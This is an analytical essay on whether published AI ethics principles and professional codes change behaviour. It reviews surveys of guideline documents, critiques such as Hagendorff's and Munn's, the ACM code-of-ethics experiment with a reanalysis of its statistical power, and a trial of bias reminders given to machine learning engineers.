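# Do AI ethics principles change behavior? The evidence and its limits

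## What AI ethics principles are and what surveys of them measure

AI ethics principles, which many issuers call guidelines, are statements of values such as transparency or fairness that an organisation publishes for people who build or use artificial intelligence to follow. Companies, governments, universities and professional bodies began publishing them in large numbers after about 2016, and critics soon objected that they change nothing. Much of the evidence people cite for this objection is about the documents rather than behaviour. It includes a 2019 map of 84 guidelines and Thilo Hagendorff's critique of 22, which first circulated as the preprint *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019).

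The Australian Government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) later used them to assess instructions to AI coding tools. The fairness principle is a single sentence stating that AI systems should be inclusive and accessible, and should not discriminate unfairly against individuals, communities or groups. It includes no test for what counts as unfair and no penalty for unfair discrimination.

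A code of ethics is a set of duties that a profession or employer issues to its own members or staff. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has one, and a 2018 experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether reading it changes decisions. Lawyers classify both principles and codes as "soft law", which BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* defines as non-binding norms meant to influence behaviour without direct legal enforcement. The paper's leading examples are from intergovernmental bodies. They are the AI Principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Codes are much rarer than principles. *Soft law 2.0*, which summarises 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019 collected by researchers at Arizona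 State University, lists 158 sets of principles and 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct. More than half of the programmes are recommendations and strategies.

### Ethics washing and the two meanings of "toothless"

Ethics washing means publishing ethical statements to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, likens it to greenwashing. Wagner (2018) made an early version of the charge in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, arguing that companies and governments often see ethics as an easy alternative to government regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applied the label to cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". *How can we know if you are serious* (2025) describes a pattern that critics have in mind, in which technology firms set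 up ethics offices, advertised them as proof of good behaviour, and then closed them.

The charge combines a claim about motive with a claim about conduct, and either can be true without the other. A firm might publish principles only to avoid regulation, but its engineers might later cite them in disputes with management. Another firm might sincerely believe in its principles and still not change what it does. Proof of a cynical motive therefore would not show whether the principles affected conduct.

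"Toothless" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean unenforced, with no monitoring or penalty, or ineffective, making no difference to what anyone does. A speed limit on a road without cameras or patrols is unenforced, but it still has an effect if people would drive faster without it.

### Wording, intention and conduct

A bank might publish a promise to test its lending software for racial bias. A researcher could compare the promise's wording with what other banks have published. She could also give the bank's engineers a vignette, a short invented situation, and ask whether they would delay a launch to run the test. Or she could obtain the bank's records and count the tests. Only the count measures conduct. The vignette measures what the engineers say they would do, which may make them look better than they are. Wording is by far the easiest of these to collect, which probably explains why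 there is so much research on it.

Even a count of compliance can mislead, because people can comply with a principle that didn't change what they did. Compliance means that conduct matches a stated principle, whatever the cause. Effect is the difference between what people did and what they would have done without the principle. Suppose a company that makes appointment software for dentists pledges never to sell facial recognition to the police. It complies fully, but the pledge has no effect because the company has no such product and never planned one.

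A promise can also change behavior without being fully kept. Suppose the bank tested 20% of its lending models before the promise and 60% afterwards, and that nothing else would have changed the rate. The promise then raised the rate by 40 percentage points, even though the bank broke it for four in ten models. That estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else would have changed the rate. To check it, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar banks that made no promise.

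### The 2019 map of 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) studied the wording of AI ethics principles to find out whether the world was converging on a shared idea of ethical AI. They did not study whether anyone was following those principles.

No database of such documents existed, so the researchers built a collection in stages. They started with four web pages that listed AI guidelines, which yielded 27 documents after they removed duplicates and ineligible entries. They then ran six Google searches, on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", in a private browser window so that their search history would not affect the results. They followed every link in the first 30 results of each search and screened the rest up to the 200th, which brought the total to 55. The references in those documents led to 17 more. The team monitored new releases until 23 April 2019 and added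 another 12, for a total of 84.

To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, express a moral preference for a defined course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The search excluded academic papers and legislation. One researcher tagged the relevant passages with 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 labels into 13 categories and merged overlapping categories, leaving 11 principles.

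Of the 84 documents, private companies issued 19, government agencies 18, research institutions nine, intergovernmental bodies eight, and non-profits and professional associations seven each. About 88% were published after 2016. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Only 24 documents addressed the issuer's own members or employees. This makes it harder to test whether issuers keep their word, because documents that offer advice to everyone contain few commitments about the issuer's own conduct.

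A year later Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the exercise for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation, this time with 116 documents and without intergovernmental issuers. The ranking barely moved:

| Principle | Of 84 documents (2019) | Of 116 documents (2020) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
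| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

The top five principles are the same in both collections, and no principle appears in every document in either one. This match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the 2019 list was one of the sources for the 2020 search and the two collections overlap.

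Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same word for a principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to, and how to carry it out. Some issuers took transparency, the most common principle, to mean disclosing source code, while others meant disclosing how a system uses data or what its limits are. Most justified transparency as a way to reduce harm, but some justified it on legal grounds or as a way to win trust. To achieve it, private companies mostly proposed technical fixes, while data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits. Documents also differed on who is accountable for an AI system, naming developers, designers, institutions or the entire industry.

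*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) reviews 200 documents and gives examples of the same word being used with different meanings. In one policy paper, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all, while in a set of principles from New Zealand it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A company could meet the New Zealand standard by doing nothing, but it would not meet the policy paper's.

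"Transparency" has several meanings, so nobody can score a firm's conduct against it without first choosing one. Principles can also conflict with each other. For example, collecting larger and more varied data to reduce bias may conflict with giving people control over their own data. Jobin and colleagues concluded that it remained unclear which principle should take priority in such cases, who should enforce ethical oversight, and how institutions could comply.

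The researchers acknowledged several limits. Guidelines are scattered across websites outside the scholarly databases, so another team could not replicate the search as closely as it could for an ordinary literature review. The results may favour English-language documents. Sorting passages into themes required judgement, even with two people doing it, and new documents kept appearing. Another limit is that the count gives a company's web page the same weight as a parliamentary committee's full report.

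The map provides very little evidence that principles are ineffective, because it records their wording and doesn't measure conduct. Jobin and colleagues mention the suspicion that companies use high-level soft policy to escape regulation, but they report it as other people's criticism, citing Wagner, and don't test it. In the follow-up, Ienca and Vayena, who produced the map with Jobin, described soft law as a useful tool for exerting practical influence on public decisions about AI. They also warned that private companies' self-regulation was at particular risk of being promoted as a way around mandatory rules.

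### How many guidelines had enforcement

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, addressed the critics' complaint more directly by checking the AI ethics guidelines in its public inventory for enforcement mechanisms. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, April 2020) reported that only ten of more than 160 entries, about 6%, had practical ones. Most of the rest were voluntary commitments or general recommendations, and many had wording that played down their scope, such as calling the text a proposal or an aid to orientation.

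The figure is much higher in the Arizona State University collection, where about 30% of the 634 programmes publicly mention enforcement or implementation mechanisms, according to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a mechanism. The list in *Soft law 2.0* includes staff training, a dedicated budget and an internal "champion" for the issue, none of which is monitoring or a penalty. The collection also extends well beyond ethics guidelines, to technical standards and certification schemes. On either figure, most of these documents had no visible enforcement at the end of the 2010s, though an employer can discipline staff under a code without making it public.

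Corrêa and colleagues, who drew partly on AlgorithmWatch's inventory, found that 98% of their 200 documents were guidelines that imposed no legal obligation. People can still lose their jobs over a document that isn't legally binding. The same study found that only 2% of the documents offered practical tools for carrying out the principles.

Haas and Gießler predicted that many of the guidelines would probably fail to prevent damage, and wondered whether unenforceable guidelines might be worse than none. They may be right, but their count supports only the claim that the guidelines are unenforced. Whether they are also ineffective depends on how people behave, which an inventory of documents cannot show.

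### Principles written as instructions to coding agents

By 2026 people were also writing ethical instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and edit code with varying degrees of supervision. Developers steer these agents with configuration files, most of them plain-text instructions stored alongside the project. In a study from October 2026, Gao and colleagues examined 40,079 such files from 8,893 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Two language models checked each section of each file against Australia's eight principles, and a file counted if either model flagged any part of it. The researchers compared the results with files they had labelled by hand and estimated that 85% of flagged files contained an ethics-related statement, and that the models caught 89% of the files that had one.

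Such statements appeared in 39.4% of files and 61.5% of projects. Accountability was the most common theme, appearing in 20.6% of files, usually as an instruction to stop and get human approval before acting. Fairness appeared in 5.6% of files. The team read 93 fairness files closely and found instructions about translating menus and supporting screen readers, but none about discrimination or bias, although the Australian principle explicitly mentions discrimination.

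Gao and colleagues do not treat the 39.4% as evidence that published principles have shaped daily practice. They matched instructions to principles by content, and they say that some instructions may just reflect good engineering. A rule against leaking passwords, for example, would probably appear in many of these files even if no government had published anything about privacy. Almost all the instructions are prose, which an agent may disregard. Scripts, permission settings and connections to outside tools, some of which can block an action, made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files, though the researchers think their method may have missed some constraints written as code. Whether agents follow the instructions is, in their words, "untested", and they suggest building benchmarks from realistic programming tasks to find out whether the instructions change what an agent does.

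## The case that principles are toothless, and the replies

The case against AI ethics principles usually starts with the published version of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). Hagendorff opens by asking whether guidelines have an actual impact on human decisions in AI, and his short answer is "No, most often not". On the next page he writes that he addresses implementation "from a theoretical perspective". He collected no new data on conduct, though his claim about it could still be right. He bases it on a reading of the guidelines, an argument about incentives, one experiment by other researchers and a list of goals that nobody has met.

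### What the 22 guidelines cover

Hagendorff selected a sample of documents rather than attempting a full census like the 2019 map. He searched six databases and search engines for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines", followed every link in the first 25 results and checked the references for more. He took three more documents from AlgorithmWatch's inventory. He excluded anything more than five years old or not in English. He also excluded most documents about a single country, but kept one each from the European Union, the United States and China as the three largest AI "superpowers". He left out most company policies too, but kept the short lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM because media coverage had made them well known.

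Six of the 22 documents come from two organisations, so the set is less varied than it may appear. Four are annual reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and two are editions of the same text from the IEEE, an engineers' association. The documents also differ greatly in length, with 75 words in Microsoft's list and more than 100,000 in the second IEEE edition.

Hagendorff marked which of 22 issues each document covered. An issue counted only if the document discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, except in documents so short that they consisted entirely of brief mentions. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 18 of the 22 documents and accountability in 17, or about 80%. Transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 16. Privacy had ranked fifth in the 2019 map, so the ranking depends a good deal on which documents researchers pick and how they count.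 Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were those that engineers had technical fixes for or could develop them for, such as tools for reducing bias. Yet only two of the documents contained any real technical explanation.

Only two documents covered the hidden harms of AI, such as its energy use and the low pay of workers who label training data. Hardly any discussed political abuse, such as propaganda bots or deepfakes, and none discussed companies funding university AI research. The documents also left out artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness, but Hagendorff excused that omission in 2020 because he considered both topics purely speculative. The omissions are a fair criticism of the documents, but a guideline that doesn't mention deepfakes could still change how a bank tests its lending software.

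### Why Hagendorff expects guidelines to fail

A developer who ignores a guideline may lose reputation or membership of a professional body, but Hagendorff considers both threats weak. He argues that this weakness is part of the appeal of ethics to companies, because publishing guidelines suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself. The inventories of enforcement mechanisms support his view that the threats are weak. In his conclusion he goes further and writes that departing from codes has no consequences, which conflicts with the reputational costs he listed earlier.

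The commercial part of his argument is stronger. Firms want to sell AI products quickly, and stopping to consider ethics takes time. Hagendorff cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane". He adds that talk of an AI race between countries makes caution look like losing. Later work is consistent with this. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but reported pressure to focus on performance and innovation. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared governance documents and public reports on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and described ethical oversight that remains formally in place but loses its authority over decisions. The case studies were not designed to isolate causes, so they can't show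 that competition was responsible.

Incentives like these are a good reason to expect principles to have small effects, especially where following them would cost a firm a lot of money. There is less reason to rule out an effect where compliance takes little work, as when a team only has to write down where its data came from.

Hagendorff also argues that engineers have neither systematic training in ethics nor the standing within their companies to raise concerns. Only three of the 22 guidelines he reviewed mention protecting whistleblowers, so most don't propose even that remedy. But these points don't show how engineers behave after reading a guideline. For that he relies on the ACM experiment, and he takes its null result to mean that codes have almost no effect.

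For the rest of his evidence, Hagendorff compares the goals in the guidelines with the state of the world. He finds several goals "massively underachieved", among them diversity, human autonomy and social cohesion. On diversity, he reports that men made up about 80% of professors at leading universities such as Stanford and Oxford, and more than 70% of applicants for AI jobs in the United States. Those figures come from the 2018 edition of the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, and Hagendorff dates 14 of the 22 guidelines to 2018 or 2019. Most of the guidelines therefore had little or no time to affect the figures.

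Newer figures wouldn't settle the matter either, because an unmet goal shows a lack of compliance, but the guidelines may still have had an effect. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* draws the same distinction for international law. Hagendorff doesn't estimate how the AI industry would have behaved without guidelines. He also accepts that it is hard to tell whether efforts to meet some goals, including safety and human oversight, are succeeding.

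Hagendorff also reports evidence on the other side. Researchers had made "great progress" on privacy, fairness and explainability, for example with methods that protect people's privacy while learning from their data. Google withdrew from the military project Maven after employees protested, and Microsoft staff protested against the company's work for US immigration enforcement. Hagendorff notes that fear of losing reputation, and with it money, may explain such cases as well as ethical conviction does. The cases are weak evidence that principles work, because nobody knows what would have happened without the principles. Some of the privacy research he cites dates from 2013 and 2014, before the earliest dated guideline in his sample.

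He makes a good case that guidelines were unenforced and that many people had reasons to ignore them. That makes "No, most often not" a reasonable prediction, but he hasn't tested it. He would keep guidelines and add technical detail, modeled on the datasheet, a standard form recording how someone collected a dataset and what it is suitable for. He also wants developers to cultivate virtues such as courage and honesty, and he calls for new laws, independent audits and bodies that handle complaints.

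### Munn's three charges

Munn (2022) offers a harsher critique in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, calling AI ethics principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. He argues that they are meaningless because their key terms are so contested that a company can define them to fit decisions it has already made. He notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI as sustainable. He considers the principles isolated because they enter an industry and an education system that largely ignore ethics. He cites a survey of 12 Australian university curricula, which found that they covered professionalism but neglected larger aims such as improving society.

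He calls AI ethics principles toothless for two reasons. First, they lack penalties. For example, Google announced an outside council in 2019 to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop them. Second, they lack friction with business, meaning they rarely require anything that would hurt a company's products or earnings. Fines wouldn't solve this second problem, because a principle that requires only what a company would do anyway has no effect, however large the penalty.

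Much of Munn's evidence comes from other critics, including Hagendorff, so the two papers are not independent support for the same conclusion. He also cites the ACM experiment. His most direct evidence about AI companies comes from interviews that Vakkuri and colleagues conducted at five firms developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said their development practices didn't take it into account. But five companies are a small sample, and the interviews had no comparison that could show whether principles had changed anything.

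Munn also calls the focus on principles dangerous because it takes money and expertise away from better work. He assumes a "zero-sum world" and doesn't estimate how much money was involved or where it would otherwise have gone. His preferred alternatives include audits, datasheets, lawsuits, fines and consultation with the communities that AI harms most. He also suggests that professional societies can exert force through codes of conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that written norms are useless.

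### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI initiatives chose principles that closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that these principles are likely to achieve less in AI than in medicine because AI development lacks four supports that medicine has.

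Doctors share a basic aim, the health of the patient, and have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interests. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and private companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which failures led to clearer rules. The American Medical Association issued its first code in 1847 and has since expanded it in great detail. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi atrocities in human experimentation. Mittelstadt finds the codes of the ACM and the IEEE short and theoretical by comparison.

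Medicine has also developed proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors rarely apply a principle such as autonomy directly. They follow hospital policies and precedents, and ethics committees assess difficult cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is lower. Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) can expel a member, but programmers generally don't need a licence, so a former member can keep working.

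Mittelstadt's conclusion is more modest than Munn's. He argues that principles can't guarantee ethical AI on their own, but they may still make some difference, and he says they can raise awareness and focus public debate. His comparison with medicine can't show which of its supports matters most, because medicine has all of them at once. He also cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, on codes and behaviour at work. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This is the best evidence in the three critiques that an unenforced code is likely to be ineffective, although it concerns professional behaviour in general, not AI development.

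Later writers sometimes cite Mittelstadt for more than he showed. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* cites him for the claim that there is "little evidence" that framework documents have meaningfully changed the ethical design of AI systems. That was true in 2019, but few people had looked for such evidence. At about the same time, Hagendorff wrote that researchers had published little or nothing on how companies put ethical goals into practice.

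### The replies

Defenders of guidelines concede that a guideline is toothless on its own, but they don't consider this a fault, because they see enforcement as a separate job for other institutions. One model is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their products meet European standards on matters such as health and safety. Companies could certify their AI systems in a similar way, or make legally binding announcements that they follow a particular guideline, which would make them liable for breaking it. Guidelines can also develop into technical standards that legislators can use in regulations.

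A critic could answer that in all these cases enforcement changed behavior, rather than the principles. But an inspector needs a rule to inspect against, and someone has to write it. If a voluntary guideline later supplies the wording of a law, it has affected conduct through the law, even if everyone ignored it while it was voluntary. Similarly, Mittelstadt writes that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to regulation giving developers clear duties towards users.

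The defenders also reject the charge that principles are too vague to guide anyone. Some guidelines are detailed, and one set contains more than 70 specific requirements. Some vagueness in high-level principles is also unavoidable. When a trait is more common in one group than in another and software can't predict it perfectly, some reasonable measures of fairness conflict, so no system can satisfy them all. The defenders argue that a good guideline makes developers choose a measure and explain the choice publicly. This is a fair answer to the charge that principles are meaningless, but it only concerns what the documents contain, and a requirement to explain trade-offs has no effect if developers skip it.

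Another defence is that principles may shape professional culture. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy will make sure a patient understands the options, while one who thinks doctors know best may do the minimum the consent rules require. Principles might similarly make AI developers more willing to follow the spirit of a regulation. If so, their effects would build up slowly and mostly alongside other rules, and a short experiment could easily miss them. The weakness of this defence is that its supporters can explain away almost any null result by saying culture needs more time.

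Supporters of soft law put more weight on incentives. *Soft law 2.0* gives the example of video game publishers, who created an age-rating system to keep the government out of their industry. Critics see the same motive behind AI ethics principles, but here it produced a working scheme. The same article suggests that insurers, research funders and journals could require compliance with AI guidelines before providing cover, grants or publication. A company that needs insurance would then have a reason to comply even without a law.

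Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, agree with the critics that current AI ethics is "largely ineffective" and prone to manipulation by industry. They blame an approach built on principles, and argue that using ethics as a substitute for law "risks its abuse and misuse". But they also say that ethics has powerful teeth that the field barely uses. As Segerdahl, a research ethicist at Uppsala University, summarises their argument, ethics should keep renewing people's ability to see what is new, such as an unfamiliar form of surveillance or dependence on technology. A set of fixed principles that works like a weak law does this badly. On this account, adding fines to a list of principles would make it enforceable like law without improving the ethics.

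### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders largely agree that AI ethics principles are toothless in that they are unenforced. Even a Brookings article favourable to soft law calls the lack of enforcement the approach's main weakness. Many on both sides also want similar remedies, including audits, standards and law. Much of the argument over "toothless" is therefore about whether to blame the guidelines for the lack of institutions to enforce them.

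They disagree more about whether principles are ineffective. That dispute involves two questions: whether a code of ethics changes an individual's decisions, and whether organisations act differently because of the principles they publish. Researchers can test the first by showing the code to some people and not to others.

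## Does reading a code of ethics change what an individual decides?

Critics of AI ethics principles usually cite one experiment for this part of their case. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the ACM's code works as a basis for ethical decisions, as the ACM says it intends. The researchers knew of no earlier test. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and paid a survey company to find 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience.

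### How the experiment worked

Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. They told the first group, 29 students and 49 professionals, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the second group, 34 students and 56 professionals, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them no code.

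Everyone then read 11 vignettes in random order and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One vignette resembled a real dispute in which an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home and then left for a competitor. In it, participants could download data to a personal drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

McNamara and colleagues first interviewed software engineering researchers to collect dilemmas, but the interviewees struggled to recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing their own. The team then turned to 82 posts about ethics on a question-and-answer site for programmers. The posts fell into six topics, including user data, code quality and honesty with customers, but AI was not among them. The team also adapted vignettes from Cleek and Leonard (1998), who had used a similar design to test corporate codes on business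 students and found no significant effect. After a trial run with nine graduate students, the team favoured vignettes that had divided opinion, because a code can't improve decisions that everyone already gets right.

The researchers tested each vignette separately, for students and then for professionals, to see whether answers differed between the two experimental groups. With 11 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 43% chance that at least one will look significant even if the code has no effect, so they corrected for this by using a stricter threshold. No vignette showed a statistically significant difference for either students or professionals.

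The researchers also checked whether students had looked at the material. Two apparently hadn't, and excluding them didn't change the result. For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't track the professionals this way, so nobody knows how many opened the full code.

Both groups heard that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the ACM code with a general appeal to ethics. If both messages made people equally more careful, the experiment would show no difference between them. The comparison is useful to a company that already talks about ethics and is considering adopting the code, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company that never mentions ethics started doing so.

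Nearly all participants (59 of the 63 students and 100 of the 105 professionals) also said ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A null result means that a test found no statistically significant difference, which doesn't show that the difference is zero. We can use the published counts to calculate how large an effect the test could have missed. The intervals, power figures and reanalysis below are new calculations from those counts, not results that McNamara and colleagues reported.

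One vignette closely resembles the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran software that cut pollution only when it detected an official test. The published table labels the two options only as A and B, but the students' answers show that A must have been the option to build the cheating software. Nineteen students recognised the scandal, and none of them said they would build the software. Only 16 of the 63 students chose something other than B, so at least three of those nineteen must have chosen B, which means B can't have been the cheating option.

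Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43%) chose A, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group (38%). The share willing to cheat was therefore about 5 percentage points higher in the group that saw the code. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −13 to +24 points. The code could therefore cut cheating from 38% to about 24%, a worthwhile reduction, or make it much more common. The data do count against a very large benefit, such as halving the rate, which would take a drop of 19 points.

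Other vignettes have similarly wide intervals:

| Vignette (professionals only) | Chose A with the code | Chose A without it | Gap in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen-like | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5 | −13 to +24 |
| User data collection | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) | −9 | −27 to +9 |
| Intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | +21 | +3 to +40 |
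| Waymo-like | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | −1 | −12 to +11 |

The intellectual property gap is the largest in the study, and its interval excludes zero. Rerunning the researchers' test on those answers gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if the code had no effect. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but with 11 tests, an isolated result must fall below about 0.0045 to remain significant after correction. The gap is probably due to chance, especially since the students showed almost no difference on the same vignette (45% against 47%).

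In the Waymo-like vignette, only 11% of professionals in the control group, and one of the 34 students, chose to take the data home, which left little room for a code of ethics to improve their decisions.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real effect of a given size. Suppose half the control group would choose the ethical option. With about 50 people per group, a single uncorrected test has the conventional 80% power only if the code shifts that share by about 27 percentage points. For the students, with about 30 per group, the figure is about 35 points. The correction for multiple tests raises both figures. The researchers would have needed about 390 people per group to detect a 10-point shift with 80% power. They acknowledge that more participants might have produced significant results.

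The researchers could also have used the same participants but removed much of the noise by counting each person's ethical choices across all 11 vignettes and comparing the group averages. If people's answers to different vignettes were unrelated, about 50 professionals per group would be enough to detect an average shift of roughly 8 points. In practice, the smallest detectable shift would be somewhat larger, because someone who is careful in one situation is probably careful in others. This test would also miss the effect of a code that helped on a few topics and did nothing on the rest.

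The other main limitation is that the experiment measured intentions, which larger samples wouldn't fix. Nobody in it faced a manager, a deadline or the loss of a bonus. McNamara and colleagues note that measuring intentions instead of behaviour is common in this field. About one answer in ten was "unsure". They point out that real dilemmas rarely offer only two actions, so some participants may have answered "unsure" because they would have done neither.

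The wish to look good clearly didn't decide every answer, since 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build the cheating software.

### The students who remembered Volkswagen

The experiment's one statistically significant result concerned participants' recognition of a news story, not the code. After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Nobody mentioned the Waymo dispute, but 19 students and one professional mentioned Volkswagen. None of those 19 students had chosen to build the cheating software, compared with 12 (27%) of the other 44 students (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking developers' decisions to notorious cases might work better than a code.

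Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal might change what people decide, but this comparison can't establish that. The researchers randomly assigned the code, but not knowledge of the scandal. Students who follow news about corporate wrongdoing may already care more about ethics, in which case they would have refused to cheat even if they had never heard of Volkswagen. It's also unclear what the question measured. Only one of 105 experienced developers mentioned Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but it was worldwide news, so presumably far more had heard of it. A mention may show that someone made the connection while reading the vignette, or just that they bothered to write it down. A proper test would give the story to a random subset of participants beforehand.

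### Earlier studies of codes

McNamara and colleagues' 2018 result differs from most earlier findings. They cite six earlier studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no significant effect. They describe all eight as studies of simulated decisions in other fields.

Still, a count of six against two is weak evidence that codes work. It gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and journals may be less willing to publish null results. The same three researchers also wrote two of the six favourable studies, so those two are less independent of each other than they look.

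The evidence closest to computing is mixed. One of the favourable studies, Peterson (2002), was about guidelines on computer ethics. But Harrington (1996) found that codes had little effect on information systems employees' attitudes to abuses such as writing viruses or breaking into computers, and that a person's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. Harrington's study was about computer misuse, however, while the ACM experiment was about decisions developers make when building software.

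### How the result grew in the retelling

McNamara and colleagues reported that the code had "no observed effect" compared with the control group. The headline of the press release from their university, NC State, omits that qualification: *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018). Its text says only that the code does not appear to affect decisions, and Murphy-Hill says in the release that the team was "unable to find any effect".

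Others have treated the failure to detect an effect as evidence of its size. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* says the main result shows that the effectiveness of guidelines or codes "is almost zero". An experiment that can't rule out a 13-point fall in cheating doesn't support that estimate. Hagendorff quotes the original sentence about statistical significance a few lines later, so a careful reader can see that the two claims differ. Anandayuvaraj's *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2022), a short review for a site about software research, accurately reports that the code had no observable effect. In the next paragraph, however, Anandayuvaraj assumes that a code "does not produce ethical decision-making" and asks what would.

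Later accounts of the study also present survey answers as behaviour. Hagendorff writes that codes do not change what technology professionals do. Munn correctly reports that the code made no discernible difference compared with a control group, but adds that developers "did not alter their established ways of working", which the researchers never observed. Munn also introduces the study as evidence from the production environments where companies develop AI, but the participants answered a questionnaire about an imaginary employer and ordinary software.

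*Can a Code of Ethics Influence Ethical Decision Making In Software Engineering?* (2019), published by NSPE, an American engineers' society, concludes from the experiment that having a code isn't enough to encourage ethical behaviour. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the experiment to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. Both conclusions may be true, but they go beyond this experiment, which didn't compare a code alone with a code backed by training or penalties.

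*Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) accurately reports in one sentence that survey responses showed no statistically significant difference between people who had read a code and people who hadn't.

### A trial that measured what engineers built

Examining engineers' work is a better test than asking them what they would do. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) did this with about 400 machine learning engineers. Roughly four in five were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a university, and the researchers hired another 60 as freelancers. The researchers asked every engineer to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The researchers then ran the algorithms on 20,000 people whose actual test scores they knew. They also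 submitted pairs of candidates identical except for gender, to see whether the predictions changed.

They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received representative training data. The other three received data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of the population. Of these three, one got no further help and served as the control group, one got a short non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples.

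The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (scatter in the predictions) rather than bias (error that leans consistently in one direction). Suppose a woman's true score is 250, and different engineers' algorithms predict anything from 210 to 250, averaging 230. If a reminder narrows the range to between 220 and 240, the predictions are closer to the truth overall, but they are still 20 points too low on average. A company that issued the reminder to make its hiring software fairer to women would get more accurate software, but most of the bias would remain.

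Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and they produced worse algorithms than engineers who got only the reminder. Those who understood it may simply have been better engineers, so their success is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups. Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias in the predictions to biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The researchers' four-page summary gives no effect sizes for the reminder or the technical paper, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

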